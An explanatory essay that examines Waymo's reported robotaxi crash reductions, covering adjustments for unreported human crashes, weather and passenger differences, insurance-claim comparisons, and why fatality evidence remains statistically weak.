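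In its latest analysis, which covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found that its cars were in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). Waymo did the analysis itself, and the figure depends on more than how the roads were matched.

Human drivers don't report many minor crashes to police, whereas American regulators require Waymo to report its own. In earlier comparisons, Waymo corrected for this with a government estimate that about 32 percent of human injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the human rate by 0.68 raises it by 47 percent. If the 2026 analysis uses the same correction, Waymo's 82 percent advantage would fall to about 74 percent without it. That is still a large advantage, but 8 points of the original figure would depend on an uncertain estimate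 of unreported crashes.

Even when human and driverless crash rates are matched by place, the weather can still differ. If a company takes its cars off the road in a storm, that works like abstention, because the human record includes the storm and the cars' record doesn't. Waymo's cars can also request advice from remote staff in confusing situations, so some of the hardest moments involve a person. With these practices, the crash rate describes the company's whole service, including its decisions about when to drive. Neither practice is a fault, and a cautious human driver might stay home in a storm too.

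The passengers and vehicles also differ. A robotaxi spends part of its time driving to the next customer with nobody inside to injure. It is also newer than the average car and has modern safety equipment, while the human drivers include people in old vehicles and people who are drunk, exhausted or inexperienced. Comparing robotaxis with all these drivers is the right way to estimate what would happen if robotaxis replaced a random sample of the traffic. A sober, experienced driver deciding whether to take a robotaxi would need a comparison with similar drivers, and the robotaxi's advantage would probably be smaller.

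Simple crash counts also include crashes that were mostly someone else's fault. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re tried to correct for this in 2024 by comparing insurance claims for which Waymo or the human driver was liable. Across 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than a human baseline adjusted for location. Insurance claims and crash counts both favor Waymo, which makes the advantage harder to explain as an artifact of police reporting, although Waymo's involvement means the study wasn't fully independent.

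The evidence is much weaker for deaths, which are rare. If people have r fatal crashes per mile, a fleet that was no safer would have a probability of about (1 − r)ⁿ of driving n miles without one. Setting this to 5 percent gives n ≈ 3/r. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and got 275 million miles. Waymo has driven almost that far, but not without a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped traffic in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Even with no deaths, Waymo would have met only a standard based on the national death rate, which includes deaths on country roads and motorways, where it had hardly driven.

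Waymo's figures are among the best evidence that a machine makes fewer serious errors than people at an everyday task, because the company has recorded many miles and matched much of the exposure between its cars and human drivers. The figures apply only to the streets and conditions in which its cars have driven. Reweighting cannot extend them to a snowbound mountain road, because it needs at least some driverless miles there to weight.
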